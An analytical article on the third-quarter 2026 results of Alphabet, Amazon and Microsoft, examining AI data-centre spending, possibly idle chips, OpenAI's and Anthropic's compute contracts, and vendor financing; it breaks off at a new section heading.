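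On 30 October, a user reported that the AI Mode button had disappeared from Google's search bar, and some news sites interpreted this as a retreat by Google. Rijo found that the story was based entirely on that one post. The user still had AI Mode in other sessions, and a specialist site could not reproduce the change. Google often tests such changes on small groups of users.

AI is probably slowing the growth of Google's search revenue, and the best evidence points to Google's own AI Mode rather than its rivals' products. Search revenue still rose by about $6.8 billion from a year earlier. There is no public figure for how much of the slowdown AI Mode caused. Matching the second quarter's 17% growth would have taken another $2.8 billion of revenue, and the other reasons Google gave must account for some of that gap.

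### Amazon: faster cloud growth and an advertising miss

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, beat expectations by more than its sales growth alone shows. Its operating income rose 55% to $17.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Its operating margin widened from about 35% to 39%, despite the depreciation on its new servers. AWS accounted for 23% of Amazon's sales and 63% of its operating income.

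Amazon's retail growth looked weak partly because the company held Prime Day, its annual sale, in the second quarter in most large countries, whereas the 2025 event fell entirely in the third. Amazon estimates that total sales would have grown by about 16% instead of 12% without the shift. If the whole difference belongs to the retail segments, their growth would have been about 11% instead of 6%. Analysts already knew about the date change, so it explains the slow growth better than it explains the shortfall against their forecasts. Operating income in the retail segments rose from $4.8 billion to $8.7 billion in North America and from $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion internationally.

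Advertising was the larger disappointment. Its sales were $19.6 billion, up 11% by Xinhua's calculation and 12% in most reports, though the 12% figure may exclude currency movements. Analysts had expected 18% growth, which would have brought sales to about $20.9 billion. The shortfall of roughly $1.2 billion was more than four times the miss in Amazon's total sales, because stronger results elsewhere offset most of it. It probably hurt profit more than a similar shortfall in retail would have, because an advert costs far less to deliver than a parcel. The change in Prime Day's timing may have moved some advertising sales out of the quarter.

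Amazon has a problem similar to Google's. In September it blocked Meta's Muse assistant from its online store, according to *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026). A shopper who sends an AI assistant to buy something doesn't see the adverts on Amazon's pages. No figures connect AI assistants to the third-quarter miss, but they give investors a reason to worry that slower advertising growth might last.

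Amazon also forecast fourth-quarter operating income of $28.5–33.5 billion, which Herrera reports was below analysts' predictions. Amazon tends to forecast cautiously, though. Its third-quarter operating income was $1.6 billion above the top of its forecast range.

Jassy defended the spending with an unusually specific growth forecast. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to reach $1 trillion of annual revenue in five to ten years. In September its revenue was running at $184 billion a year. Reaching $1 trillion in five years would take growth of about 40% a year, while reaching it in ten would take about 18%. If AWS grew by 40% in each of the first two years, it could reach the target in ten years by growing less than 14% a year after that. Jassy's argument therefore depends mostly on the forecast for 2027 and 2028, which investors will be able to check against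 AWS's results.

Jassy cited demand to support the forecast. In July he had told investors that Amazon would be short of capacity in 2026 even after spending $220 billion. Amazon reported that Bedrock, its service for running AI models, processed nearly 17 times as many tokens (small pieces of text) as a year earlier. That shows heavier use, but token counts are a poor measure of revenue when prices are changing and new models use many more tokens for each task.

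When Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan by $20 billion in July, Jassy said the main reason was the higher cost of memory chips, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). Much of the increase was therefore going to suppliers' higher prices rather than additional computing.

Amazon's cash position worsened entirely because of capex. In the year to September, its operations generated $168.3 billion in cash, $37.6 billion more than in the previous year, but its capex rose by $94.8 billion.

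Amazon's shares initially sank 5%, were down more than 6% before the earnings call began, and were down about 7% in later reports. Most of the fall came before Jassy told analysts that spending would be meaningfully higher in 2027, so that comment can have caused only a small part of it. The release that investors were reading at the time contained the sales miss, the soft forecast and the negative cash flow, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. D'Innocenzio first attributed the fall to Amazon's core business, then added worries about cash in a later version of the same story.

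Advertising and the profit forecast seem more likely than capital spending to explain the fall in Amazon's shares, because they surprised investors more. Investors had known about the $220 billion spending plan since July, and AWS had done better than they expected. Third-quarter capital spending did exceed forecasts, but Amazon kept its annual plan, so the excess could be spending brought forward from the fourth quarter.

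### Why the explanations overlap

Microsoft reported on the same evening as Alphabet, and its shares rose about 4% in after-hours trading, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). It had also spent heavily, $45.2 billion in the quarter, and its Azure cloud business grew by 48%, less than half as fast as Google Cloud. Evidently, neither AI spending nor cloud growth alone determined how investors reacted.

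Unlike Alphabet and Amazon, Microsoft beat forecasts for both revenue and profit. That supports the view that disappointing sales outside the cloud caused much of the fall in the other two companies' shares. But Microsoft also differed from them in spending less than analysts had predicted, so the comparison can't show whether sales or spending mattered more. Sales alone don't explain the falls, since Meta's shares also fell even though it beat revenue forecasts.

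The two explanations are connected, because the older businesses pay for the new one. Rijo calculated that Alphabet's third-quarter capex exceeded the operating income of Google Services, which includes search and YouTube, by about $12.2 billion. A year earlier, Alphabet could have lost a few points of search growth and still had more than $20 billion of cash left over from the quarter. Now it must replace any lost advertising profit with money from elsewhere or spend less. Investors who sold because search was slowing may therefore have been worried about capital spending too, even though Alphabet had not raised its plans.

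## Why did Microsoft lower its 2026 figure, and were its chips standing idle?

On 28 October Microsoft said it had cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside companies were late in delivering computing capacity it had agreed to rent. It said customers still wanted more capacity than it could supply. Some critics suspect that Microsoft and its rivals already own large numbers of chips that aren't running. Both could be true, because a company without enough buildings and power can have chips in storage and still be short of working computers.

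Microsoft's results for July to September beat analysts' forecasts on every main measure. The results below come from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release, and the forecasts come from Wheatley (2026), *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*.

| | Reported | Analysts expected | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $92.3bn | $90.7bn | +19% |
| Azure (cloud computing) | $33.2bn | $32.3bn | +48% |
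| Devices and Consumer division | $15.5bn | $15.1bn | −3% |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $4.89 | $4.73 | +18% |

Microsoft had never before published Azure's exact revenue in dollars. The figure implies that Azure's revenue rose by about $11 billion from a year earlier, out of a company-wide increase of roughly $15 billion. Sales of devices and of Windows licences to PC makers fell 22%. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, attributed weak PC demand to higher prices, caused by more expensive memory and storage. AI servers also use a lot of memory, so the data centre boom is probably reducing Microsoft's Windows sales.

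Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion, less than analysts had predicted. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects free cash flow to remain positive in the fiscal year ending in June 2027 (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). The shares rose about 4% in after-hours trading.

### Why the forecast fell twice

October's cut was the second in three months. In July, journalists disagreed about whether Microsoft had raised or lowered its investment plans. The transcript of that month's earnings call (Microsoft, 2026) shows that the plans were unchanged apart from an accounting change. Hood said the company would now assume that its data centres and offices last 25 years instead of 15. More of its future data centre leases would therefore count as operating leases, which Microsoft leaves out of capex. This change alone lowered the 2026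 figure to about $175 billion.

Microsoft made the October cut because of late deliveries. Some contracts for capacity on GPUs (graphics processing units, the main kind of AI chip) slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), which relayed a Business Insider report of the call.

Rented computers can count as capital spending because Microsoft adds the value of a finance lease to its capex when the lease begins. If the start moves from November to February, that value moves from the 2026 total to the 2027 total. Microsoft hasn't said whether the late contracts are finance leases, but some of them must be if their delay lowered capex.

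The amounts fit Hood's explanation well. In July she forecast capex of more than $50 billion for the July to September quarter. Actual spending was at least $4.8 billion lower, almost exactly the amount Microsoft then cut from its forecast for the year. It evidently doesn't expect to catch up before January. For the last quarter of 2026 it again forecast more than $50 billion, at the top of the $46–51 billion range its annual plan implies, and it expects spending to grow faster in the first half of 2027.

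IREN, a neocloud that counts Microsoft among its customers, has reported a delay of this sort. It had aimed to reach annualized revenue of more than $4 billion by the end of 2026, but has moved the date to January 2027, or possibly the end of February, EconoTimes reports. Its AI cloud revenue in the September quarter was $200 million, or $0.8 billion a year, so most of the capacity behind the target was not yet running. IREN attributed the delay to supplier scheduling and to a design change by a customer it didn't name. If that customer was Microsoft, "late delivery by outside suppliers" would leave out Microsoft's own part in the delay.

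Microsoft may also have wanted less rented capacity. Ten days before the results, Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, reported that Microsoft had cancelled a UK data centre project with Nscale, another neocloud. On 5 November, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was reviewing its dealings with such companies. A company that badly needs computing capacity doesn't usually drop suppliers, but it might if they deliver late or charge too much, or if its own data centres are about to open. The October cut was only 3% of the year's plan, and Microsoft expected to spend more in the following quarter, so any drop in its demand for rented capacity had not yet shown in its total spending.

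### Who gets the chips when there are too few

"We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood told analysts in October 2026. She had been reporting a shortage for at least a year. In October 2025 she said that "we have been short in Azure" and expected the shortage to last at least until June 2026, CIO Dive reported.

Other evidence supports Hood, although executives have an obvious interest in describing their problem as too many customers. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a September 2026 comparison of companies that rent out GPUs, said that "GPU supply has gone to zero." That is an exaggeration, but people who test these services would not have written it unless the market was tight. Azure's growth is better evidence. When Microsoft opened some capacity early in the second quarter, customers took it up quickly enough to raise that quarter's revenue. Hood then forecast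 growth of about 45% for the third quarter, and Azure grew by 48% despite the late deliveries.

Azure's chip shortage depends partly on how Microsoft divides its chips between Azure's customers and its own products. Hood said on the January 2026 earnings call that new GPUs go first to Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft sells to office workers and programmers, and then to research and product development (Microsoft, 2026). Azure's customers, including OpenAI, get the rest. She estimated that Azure's growth would have been above 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the second half of 2025. Its growth was 39% in the last quarter of that year.

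A rule like this makes Azure sensitive to delays. Suppose Microsoft expects 100 new chips and needs 60 of them for Copilot and research, leaving 40 for Azure. If ten arrive late, deliveries fall by 10%, but Azure gets 30 chips instead of 40, a drop of 25%. Azure still beat its forecast in the third quarter, so either the late capacity was small compared with what was already running, or Microsoft got more work out of its existing chips. Microsoft had been making such gains. In July, Nadella said its systems could handle four times as much Copilot work as at the start of the year, and Hood said these gains turned into revenue within the same quarter.

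The rule also matters for judging returns. Anyone who compares Microsoft's capex with Azure's revenue leaves out what Copilot earns and includes the cost of research chips that earn nothing directly. A chip reserved for Copilot may also be used less than one Azure rents out, since subscribers pay the same monthly fee whether or not they open the program. Microsoft has begun charging for some Copilot features by use, which ties revenue more closely to how much the chips are used.

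Nadella is also selective about Azure's customers. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that on the October call he contrasted a broad business with "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you". He would still sell to very large buyers "as long as the pricing is right". So Microsoft is short of capacity at the prices it wants to charge, and some of the unmet demand may come from AI developers who wanted a bigger discount than it would give.

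Microsoft's backlog suggests weaker demand than Hood's remarks do. Contracted sales not yet delivered stood at $677 billion at the end of September, 73% more than a year earlier but $1 billion less than at the end of June. New contracts roughly replaced the revenue Microsoft delivered during the quarter. One flat quarter may only reflect when large customers happened to sign, and a company with no spare capacity may not be trying hard to sign more.

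### Nadella's remark about chips in inventory

The best-known evidence that Microsoft's chips were idle is a remark Nadella made on the investment podcast BG2 around 1 November 2025, a year before these results. He said that a company that couldn't finish buildings near a power supply fast enough might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He added that this was his problem at the time, because he had plenty of chips but not enough warm shells (buildings with power and cooling in place).

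Nadella made the remark while arguing that the industry did not face a glut of computing. That same week, Hood told analysts that Azure was short of capacity. Microsoft could have idle chips and a capacity shortage at the same time because it lacked the buildings to put the chips to use and serve more customers. Quoted without its date, the remark sounds like an admission that Microsoft bought more chips in 2026 than customers wanted.

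Nadella does not appear to have repeated the remark in October 2026, and Hood described a different problem then. In 2025 Microsoft had chips and was waiting for buildings, whereas in 2026 it was waiting for suppliers to deliver complete, working systems. If those delays left any chips idle, they were probably the suppliers' chips, in the suppliers' buildings, and Microsoft had not yet counted them as its own spending.

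### How a chip comes to stand idle

A data centre takes much longer to build than chips take to arrive, so the company has to start with the building. It finds a site, gets permits and asks the local electricity company for a connection. The electricity company may have to build a substation or strengthen its lines, which can take years. Meanwhile, builders put up the shell, and suppliers deliver transformers, backup generators and cooling equipment. Trouble at any stage can delay the opening, as can local limits on new data centres, an issue in the midterm elections.

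The company orders chips to arrive at about the time the building should be ready. It may have to order many months ahead, and a manufacturer with other buyers waiting may not hold a delivery because the building's transformer is late. The company can refuse the delivery and risk losing its place in the queue, or accept the chips and store them in a warehouse. It often can't use them in an older building, because the newest servers draw so much power in so little space that they need liquid cooling, and many older buildings use air cooling.

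Once the building is ready, engineers still have to install the racks, connect thousands of cables and test the system. Microsoft calls the time from a chip's arrival to its first useful work "dock-to-live". Nadella said in July 2026 that Microsoft had cut this time by nearly half over the past year for new GPUs in its largest regions.

Hood plans to limit the risk of idle chips by ordering them late. When an analyst asked on the same call how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry turned out to have overbuilt, she said processors have fairly short delivery times and make up most of the cost, so Microsoft can commit to land and buildings early and add chips in stages. About three-quarters of its third-quarter capex went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. This approach works best when chips are easy to get. When supply "has gone to zero", a buyer who orders late may end up with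 an empty building, so every buyer has a reason to order early and store chips it can't yet use.

Leaving a chip idle is expensive because it loses value whether or not anyone uses it. Suppose a hypothetical chip costs $40,000 and is worth running for five years from the day it arrives. If it earns $12,000 a year after electricity and other running costs, it brings in $60,000, or $20,000 more than it cost. If it spends the first year in a warehouse, it earns for only four years and brings in $48,000, which cuts the surplus by 60%, to $8,000.

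The loss is larger if rental prices fall as newer chips come out, because the first year is then the most valuable:

| | Earns $12,000 every year | Earns $16,000 in the first year, then $2,000 less each year |
|---|---|---|
| Starts work at once | $20,000 surplus | $20,000 surplus |
| Waits one year | $8,000 surplus | $4,000 surplus |

Both columns assume that the chip becomes worthless five years after delivery. During a shortage, companies may rent out old chips for longer than they planned. If the chip earns the same rent in a sixth year, the owner recovers the income it missed, and its main loss is the cost of tying up $40,000 for a year.

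A chip waiting in a warehouse doesn't reduce the company's reported profit, because depreciation normally begins when an asset is ready for use. Until then, the company records the chip's price on the balance sheet, usually under "construction in progress," where critics have looked for idle chips.

### How many chips were idle in 2026?

Ed Zitron, a writer and prominent critic of the AI industry, has estimated that more than $200 billion of AI chips are in warehouses. The estimate relies on construction in progress, an accounting category that covers everything a company has paid for but not yet put to use. It includes half-finished buildings, substations and cooling plants as well as chips, and at Amazon it also includes ordinary warehouses.

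Buildings can make up most of construction in progress even at a company that spends most of its money on servers. For example, a company might spend $1 billion a month on buildings and $2 billion a month on servers. If each building takes 18 months to finish, money spent on it stays in construction in progress for nine months on average. Money spent on servers might stay there for one month. At any time, the balance then contains $9 billion of buildings and $2 billion of servers. Servers are two-thirds of the spending but less than a fifth of the balance, so a critic who treated most of the balance as idle chips would overstate their value several times over.

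Some chips will always be waiting because installation takes time. Microsoft bought about $34 billion of short-lived equipment in the third quarter, or some $370 million a day, so a 30-day wait between delivery and first use would mean about $11 billion of equipment not yet working. If the four hyperscalers each put 65–75% of their capex into such equipment, they bought $137–158 billion of it in the quarter. At that rate, the average wait would have to be about four months for $200 billion of it to be waiting. That is long for installation alone, but a run of late grid connections could cause it even if there were enough customers.

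In August 2026 the Guardian put the number of Microsoft's AI chips at about 2.2 million, but we can't tell from that total how many were plugged in. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and the rest of the server, running them all would take 3.3–4.4 gigawatts. Microsoft added about a gigawatt of capacity in the second quarter alone, so it could plausibly power that many chips, although its data centres also have many ordinary servers to run.

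Amazon's Andy Jassy has responded to doubts about demand by saying that customers use new capacity almost as fast as the company installs it. That is good evidence that Amazon doesn't lack customers, but it doesn't cover chips the company hasn't installed. Similarly, Nadella's offer in November 2026 to lease computing capacity from SpaceX, a rival, means that Microsoft probably had no working machines to spare. But Microsoft might well have made the same offer if its own chips were waiting for a building.

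A better check is to compare the equipment a company buys with the power it adds, since chips pile up when a company buys them faster than it adds power. In the second quarter, about two-thirds of Microsoft's $41 billion of capex, or roughly $27 billion, went on short-lived assets. Judging by SpaceX's plans, a gigawatt costs $27–50 billion in total. If equipment makes up 65–75% of that, Microsoft bought enough to fill between 0.7 and 1.6 gigawatts, and it added about one gigawatt. At the low end, it had room to install older stock as well. At the high end, it would have lacked the power to run more than a third of what it bought that quarter.

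The range is too wide to rule out a growing stockpile at Microsoft. But the time between receiving hardware and putting it into service had nearly halved, and Azure was growing faster than forecast, so the backlog of unplugged chips Nadella described in 2025 had probably shrunk by the autumn of 2026, at least relative to what the company was buying. Microsoft could remove most of the doubt by reporting uninstalled servers separately from unfinished buildings.

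## Who is buying the computing power?

AI laboratories, ordinary businesses and the technology companies' own products all use the new data centres. Two laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed most of the very large long-term contracts. Other customers still bring in most of the cloud companies' revenue, but much of it comes from email, databases and websites that have little to do with AI. The companies don't publish how much computing goes to each group, so outsiders have to estimate the split from sales and contracts.

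The computing power used by the companies' own products is the hardest part to measure, because no money changes hands when Google runs its search engine on its own chips. Meta builds mainly for itself, so its 17% share of the four hyperscalers' capex in the third quarter is a rough lower limit. Google's AI search features and Microsoft's Copilot add to that.

Part of the AI laboratories' demand for computing power comes indirectly from ordinary businesses. When a law firm pays OpenAI to use a model, for example, OpenAI pays a cloud company to run it. The laboratories use the rest of the computing power for research and for training new models, which earn nothing until customers pay to use them.

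### How much Microsoft depends on OpenAI

OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue between July and September, about 11% of the total, according to the quarterly filing cited in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices.

The $10 billion, often described as a payment, is revenue that Microsoft recorded, and some of it isn't for computing. It includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). The amount OpenAI owed Microsoft rose from $6 billion to $7.2 billion over the quarter, so Microsoft probably received closer to $8.8 billion in cash.

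In the fiscal year to June 2026, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion. If it grew at a steady rate each quarter, it was about $4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and has risen by $5.8 billion since. Azure's revenue rose by about $11 billion over the same period, so OpenAI may account for more than half of Azure's growth. Without OpenAI, Azure would have grown by about 27% instead of 48%, or by a few percentage points more if Microsoft records some of its share of OpenAI's revenue outside Azure. Microsoft's backlog from other customers grew at a similar rate, 25%, in the year to June.

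On Microsoft's July call, Amy Hood said that nearly 90% of the year's cloud revenue came from customers other than the companies building the most advanced models. A week later, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reported an analysis that put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70%. Both figures can be right, because Microsoft's $214 billion of cloud revenue includes Office subscriptions and ordinary databases, while its AI revenue is far smaller.

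A rough calculation also supports the 70% estimate. Microsoft's AI sales were running at $37 billion a year in the quarter to March, according to 界面's *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* (2026). *Microsoft Backlog Hits $627B, Azure Growth Steady at 39%, AI Revenue Soars*, a summary of that quarter's results, reports that they had risen 123% in a year. If they grew steadily at that pace, AI sales for the fiscal year would be about $34 billion, and $24.1 billion is 70% of that. Microsoft did not update its AI total in July, so the share may have changed. The 70% figure is more useful than the 90% for judging the return on AI data centres, because companies did not need to double their capex to run services such as email.

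### What the two laboratories have promised to buy

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed contracts for AI computing, lists $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Microsoft, which rents capacity as well as selling it, is third with $70.9 billion, and Meta is fourth with $65.2 billion.

The 89% figure covers only giant AI contracts, which are part of total demand. Microsoft alone has more than $300 billion of backlog from other customers, most of which the tally evidently leaves out. The total also counts contracts at their full stated value, including those for "up to" a certain sum. It may count some computing twice, once when Microsoft rents it from a neocloud and again when OpenAI rents it from Microsoft.

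The main contracts with the big cloud companies are:

| Supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250bn | at least $44.9bn |
| Oracle | about $300bn | none in the tally |
| Amazon | up to $138bn | at least $110.0bn |
| Google | – | at least $121.3bn |

Anthropic's figures are the minimum amounts in its IPO filing, as reported by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. OpenAI's figure for Amazon is the two labs' combined $248 billion there minus Anthropic's minimum.

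OpenAI made up 45% of Microsoft's backlog at the end of March, or about $282 billion. All the growth in the following quarter came from customers other than the leading AI laboratories, so OpenAI's share probably fell to about 42% by June. Adding Anthropic's minimum commitment brings the two companies' combined share to a little under half.

The two laboratories' contracts with Amazon equal about 16 months of AWS revenue at September's pace, and their contracts with Microsoft equal about 27 months of Azure revenue. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google equals about a year of Google Cloud revenue. These totals include computing that the companies have already delivered.

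Neoclouds also rely on a few buyers. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that the largest customer accounted for 30% of revenue at CoreWeave and 33% at Nebius in the September quarter. Their filings identify such customers by letter, not name. Even if the filings named them, investors might not know who was using the chips, because a hyperscaler can rent them on behalf of a laboratory.

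Some of these contracts are easier to cancel than others. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Anthropic must pay minimum amounts to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it doesn't use the computing power, although it can leave if a supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. It can also end parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft doesn't deliver the capacity, so late data centres could reduce backlog as well as this year's sales. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, because OpenAI has made no public filing of its own.

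Anthropic's total has probably grown quickly. In September, *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) cited an estimate of $517 billion, about $155 billion below the November tally. But OpenAI's total was $20 billion lower in November than in Parekh's article, so the two tallies must use somewhat different rules, and the November one could draw on more detailed filings.

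### Can OpenAI pay?

A contract that the customer can't cancel is still worth little if the customer runs out of money. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. Figures of about $70 billion had circulated a few weeks earlier because investors had adjusted OpenAI's revenue upward to compare it with Anthropic's. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, counts sales made through cloud partners.

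The same problem affects any comparison of the laboratories' growth or market value. The $50 billion figure is probably better for judging whether OpenAI can pay its suppliers, because partners keep some of the money from sales made through them.

OpenAI's annualized revenue is $50 billion, and Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is running at $40 billion a year. That leaves OpenAI roughly $10 billion a year for staff, Oracle, Amazon and everything else, so it almost certainly depends on money from investors or lenders. Its $730.4 billion of commitments equal nearly 15 years of current revenue. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost $73 billion a year, so OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by almost half just to cover them.

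Microsoft's accounts also suggest that OpenAI has had large losses. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.09 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and added $207 million a year later, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). If the earlier figure was a 27% share of OpenAI's losses, OpenAI lost more than $11 billion in three months. OpenAI may still be losing money despite the later gain, because an investor in Microsoft's position can record gains when others buy new shares at a higher price.

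OpenAI could grow enough to pay for the computing it has contracted for, and reserving it early makes sense if the company expects to, but its suppliers' revenue depends on that growth. On 8 October, after the report of the $50 billion figure, shares in CoreWeave fell 8%, Oracle 6% and the chipmaker Nvidia 3%. Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of OpenAI in these companies' filings that day or the next, and warns that the timing alone doesn't prove the report caused the falls. If it did, investors sold because a definition was corrected, without any news that OpenAI had lost customers.

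### When a supplier pays its own customer

Some suppliers own part of the AI labs that buy from them. Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI, which pledged to spend $250 billion on Azure, as Creative Strategies' *Microsoft Redefines Scale* reported at the time of the deal. Microsoft also owns a stake in Anthropic and made a $3.2 billion gain on it in the second quarter of 2026. Critics call this circular financing, because a supplier's money can go to a customer and come back as sales.

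Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $4 billion to make. The table compares this deal, before tax, with an ordinary sale to a customer that uses its own money.

| | Customer uses its own money | Chipmaker funds the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10bn | $10bn |
| Profit on the sale | $6bn | $6bn |
| Free cash flow | $6bn | $6bn |
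| Cash spent on the customer's shares | $0 | $10bn |
| Overall change in cash | +$6bn | −$4bn |
| Shares owned at the end | none | $10bn |

The first three rows are identical. Free cash flow doesn't show the difference because buying another company's shares isn't capex. In effect, the chipmaker has exchanged chips that cost it $4 billion for shares it values at $10 billion.

The deal may be an excellent one for the chipmaker if the laboratory thrives. If the laboratory fails, the chipmaker writes off the shares, and its $6 billion profit becomes a $4 billion loss. It also loses a customer, so its sales and investments fall together.

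With cloud computing, the money takes longer to come back. A cloud company might invest $10 billion in a laboratory that agrees to buy $2 billion of computing from it each year for five years. The cloud company's backlog rises by $10 billion when the laboratory signs, but it records revenue only as it delivers the computing. It must also pay for the servers first, so its capex rises and its free cash flow falls before it records most of the revenue.

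Suppliers have long financed their customers' purchases. Carmakers, for example, lend money to drivers who want cars. This is ordinary vendor finance when the customer has a use for the product, has a believable way to pay for it, and could have raised the money elsewhere on similar terms. If the customer would not have bought without the supplier's money and can't earn enough from the product to buy again, the financing hides weak demand.

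The source of the customer's other money helps to tell the two apart. If the laboratory in the example uses its chips to sell $12 billion of services to hospitals and banks, the chipmaker's money has started a business that outside customers sustain. If the laboratory sells only $2 billion of services and needs another $10 billion from the chipmaker the next year, the chipmaker is paying for most of its own sales.

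OpenAI falls somewhere between these cases. Microsoft recorded about $34 billion of revenue from it in the 15 months to September, and Microsoft's own investment could explain all of that only if it had put in a similar sum over the period. By September, OpenAI's sales to outside customers were large enough to cover Microsoft's bill but not the rest of its costs as well, so its ability to keep buying depends on investors' confidence. If some of those investors are also its suppliers, OpenAI's new orders from them are weaker evidence of demand than orders from a bank or a hospital would be.

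### Evidence that demand is strong

Microsoft and Amazon describe a shortage of computing power, which would be unlikely if demand were weak. In July Hood cited prices on the spot market, where customers rent computing at short notice, as further evidence of strong demand. In a glut, owners of idle chips would compete to rent them out and those prices would fall. Cloud sales also grew faster during 2026, but demand from a few laboratories could have caused both the shortage and the faster growth.

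Demand from ordinary businesses is better evidence that the spending can last. Microsoft had more than 30 million paid Copilot seats by July and 100,000 customers for Foundry, its service for building applications on AI models. Foundry's revenue had more than doubled in a year. Microsoft's new commercial orders, excluding OpenAI's, grew 18% from a year earlier in the second quarter, much less than the 43% growth in Azure's revenue.

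Usage-based billing may be more informative than the number of Copilot subscriptions. An employer can buy thousands of subscriptions that staff rarely use, but a customer that pays by use has some reason to stop when the work isn't worth the price. Millward reports from the October call that the number of Copilot customers paying this way grew by more than 75% in the third quarter. On GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers, AI agents' use of paid credits more than doubled.

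Both growth rates start from a low base. Microsoft introduced usage-based billing on GitHub in June and for Copilot's Cowork feature in July, when Cowork had only "thousands" of paying users. Hood expects office customers to take it up more slowly than programmers have. On 1 December Microsoft will also turn on usage-based billing by default for small businesses with Copilot, with a limit of 4,000 credits per user per month unless the customer or its reseller changes it. After that, the amount customers spend on usage will be a better measure of demand than the number of customers paying by use, because some of them won't have chosen to be billed that way.

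### Did Microsoft's orders shrink?

Reports after the October results said that Microsoft's bookings, the value of new contracts signed, had fallen and that its backlog had stalled. The backlog did stall that quarter, slipping by $1 billion. Microsoft did not list bookings among its release's highlights, but the published figures are enough to estimate them. The table combines figures from that release and Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*.

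| Quarter ending | Backlog | Bookings compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $392bn | +112% |
| December 2025 | $625bn | +230% |
| March 2026 | $627bn | −4% |
| June 2026 | $678bn | +10% |
| September 2026 | $677bn | about −14% (estimate) |

New orders should roughly equal the change in backlog plus the revenue delivered during the quarter. If cloud revenue is used to approximate revenue delivered, orders were about $73 billion in the September quarter of 2025 and $63 billion a year later, a fall of 14%. The reports that bookings shrank are therefore probably right. The estimate is rough because some customers pay as they go without signing a contract.

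Bookings could have fallen even if demand from ordinary customers held up. They had more than doubled in the year-earlier quarter, and a substantial part of that increase came from OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Hood had also warned in July that OpenAI's large contracts would make growth in bookings and backlog uneven. A bookings figure that excluded OpenAI would show whether demand from other customers fell.

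Microsoft's next year-over-year bookings comparison will look much worse because OpenAI's $250 billion commitment entered the backlog in the last quarter of 2025, when new orders came to about $285 billion by the same method. If Microsoft signs between $63 billion and $110 billion of orders in the last quarter of 2026, roughly its range in the past two quarters, bookings will be down by 60–80%. The collapse reported in any January headlines would then be mostly due to the OpenAI contract.

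### Who loses when models get cheaper?

Competition between models could weaken the laboratories even if people use more AI. Chinese companies release open-weight models, which customers can download and run on rented computers without buying access from the developer. American companies are also cutting prices. dasTECHNO reported in an October headline that OpenAI had halved the price of its GPT-6.1 Terra model. After such a cut, usage has to double to keep the model's revenue the same.

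Microsoft is making it easier for customers to switch between AI models. The number of its customers building with models from several providers rose fivefold in the first half of 2026. On the July call, Nadella said that "every model is substitutable" in the system Microsoft uses for its products, and that one of Microsoft's own small models matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. By October, 90% of Copilot queries used a setting that chooses a model based on quality, speed and cost. Microsoft is thus finding ways to replace the models of OpenAI, its largest known source of computing revenue.

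Hood answers that Azure can run any model, so Microsoft benefits from growing demand whichever one customers choose. If customers switch to a cheaper model, this works only when their usage grows enough to offset the lower price. In a made-up example, a business pays a laboratory $100 a month, and the laboratory spends $50 of it on cloud computing. The business then switches to an open-weight model that does the same work on the same cloud for $20 a month. The laboratory loses $100 of monthly revenue and the cloud company loses $30. If the lower price leads the business to use three times as much, the cloud company receives $60, more than the original $50, but the laboratory still receives nothing.

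Cheap models are therefore less of a threat to a cloud company with many small customers than to one that has built data centres for a laboratory. The laboratory owes the same minimum payments even when its prices fall. If it can't pay, the cloud company has to find other users for the chips, possibly at lower rents. Many of those users would be the businesses that had switched to cheaper models.

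## How are the companies paying for the data centres?

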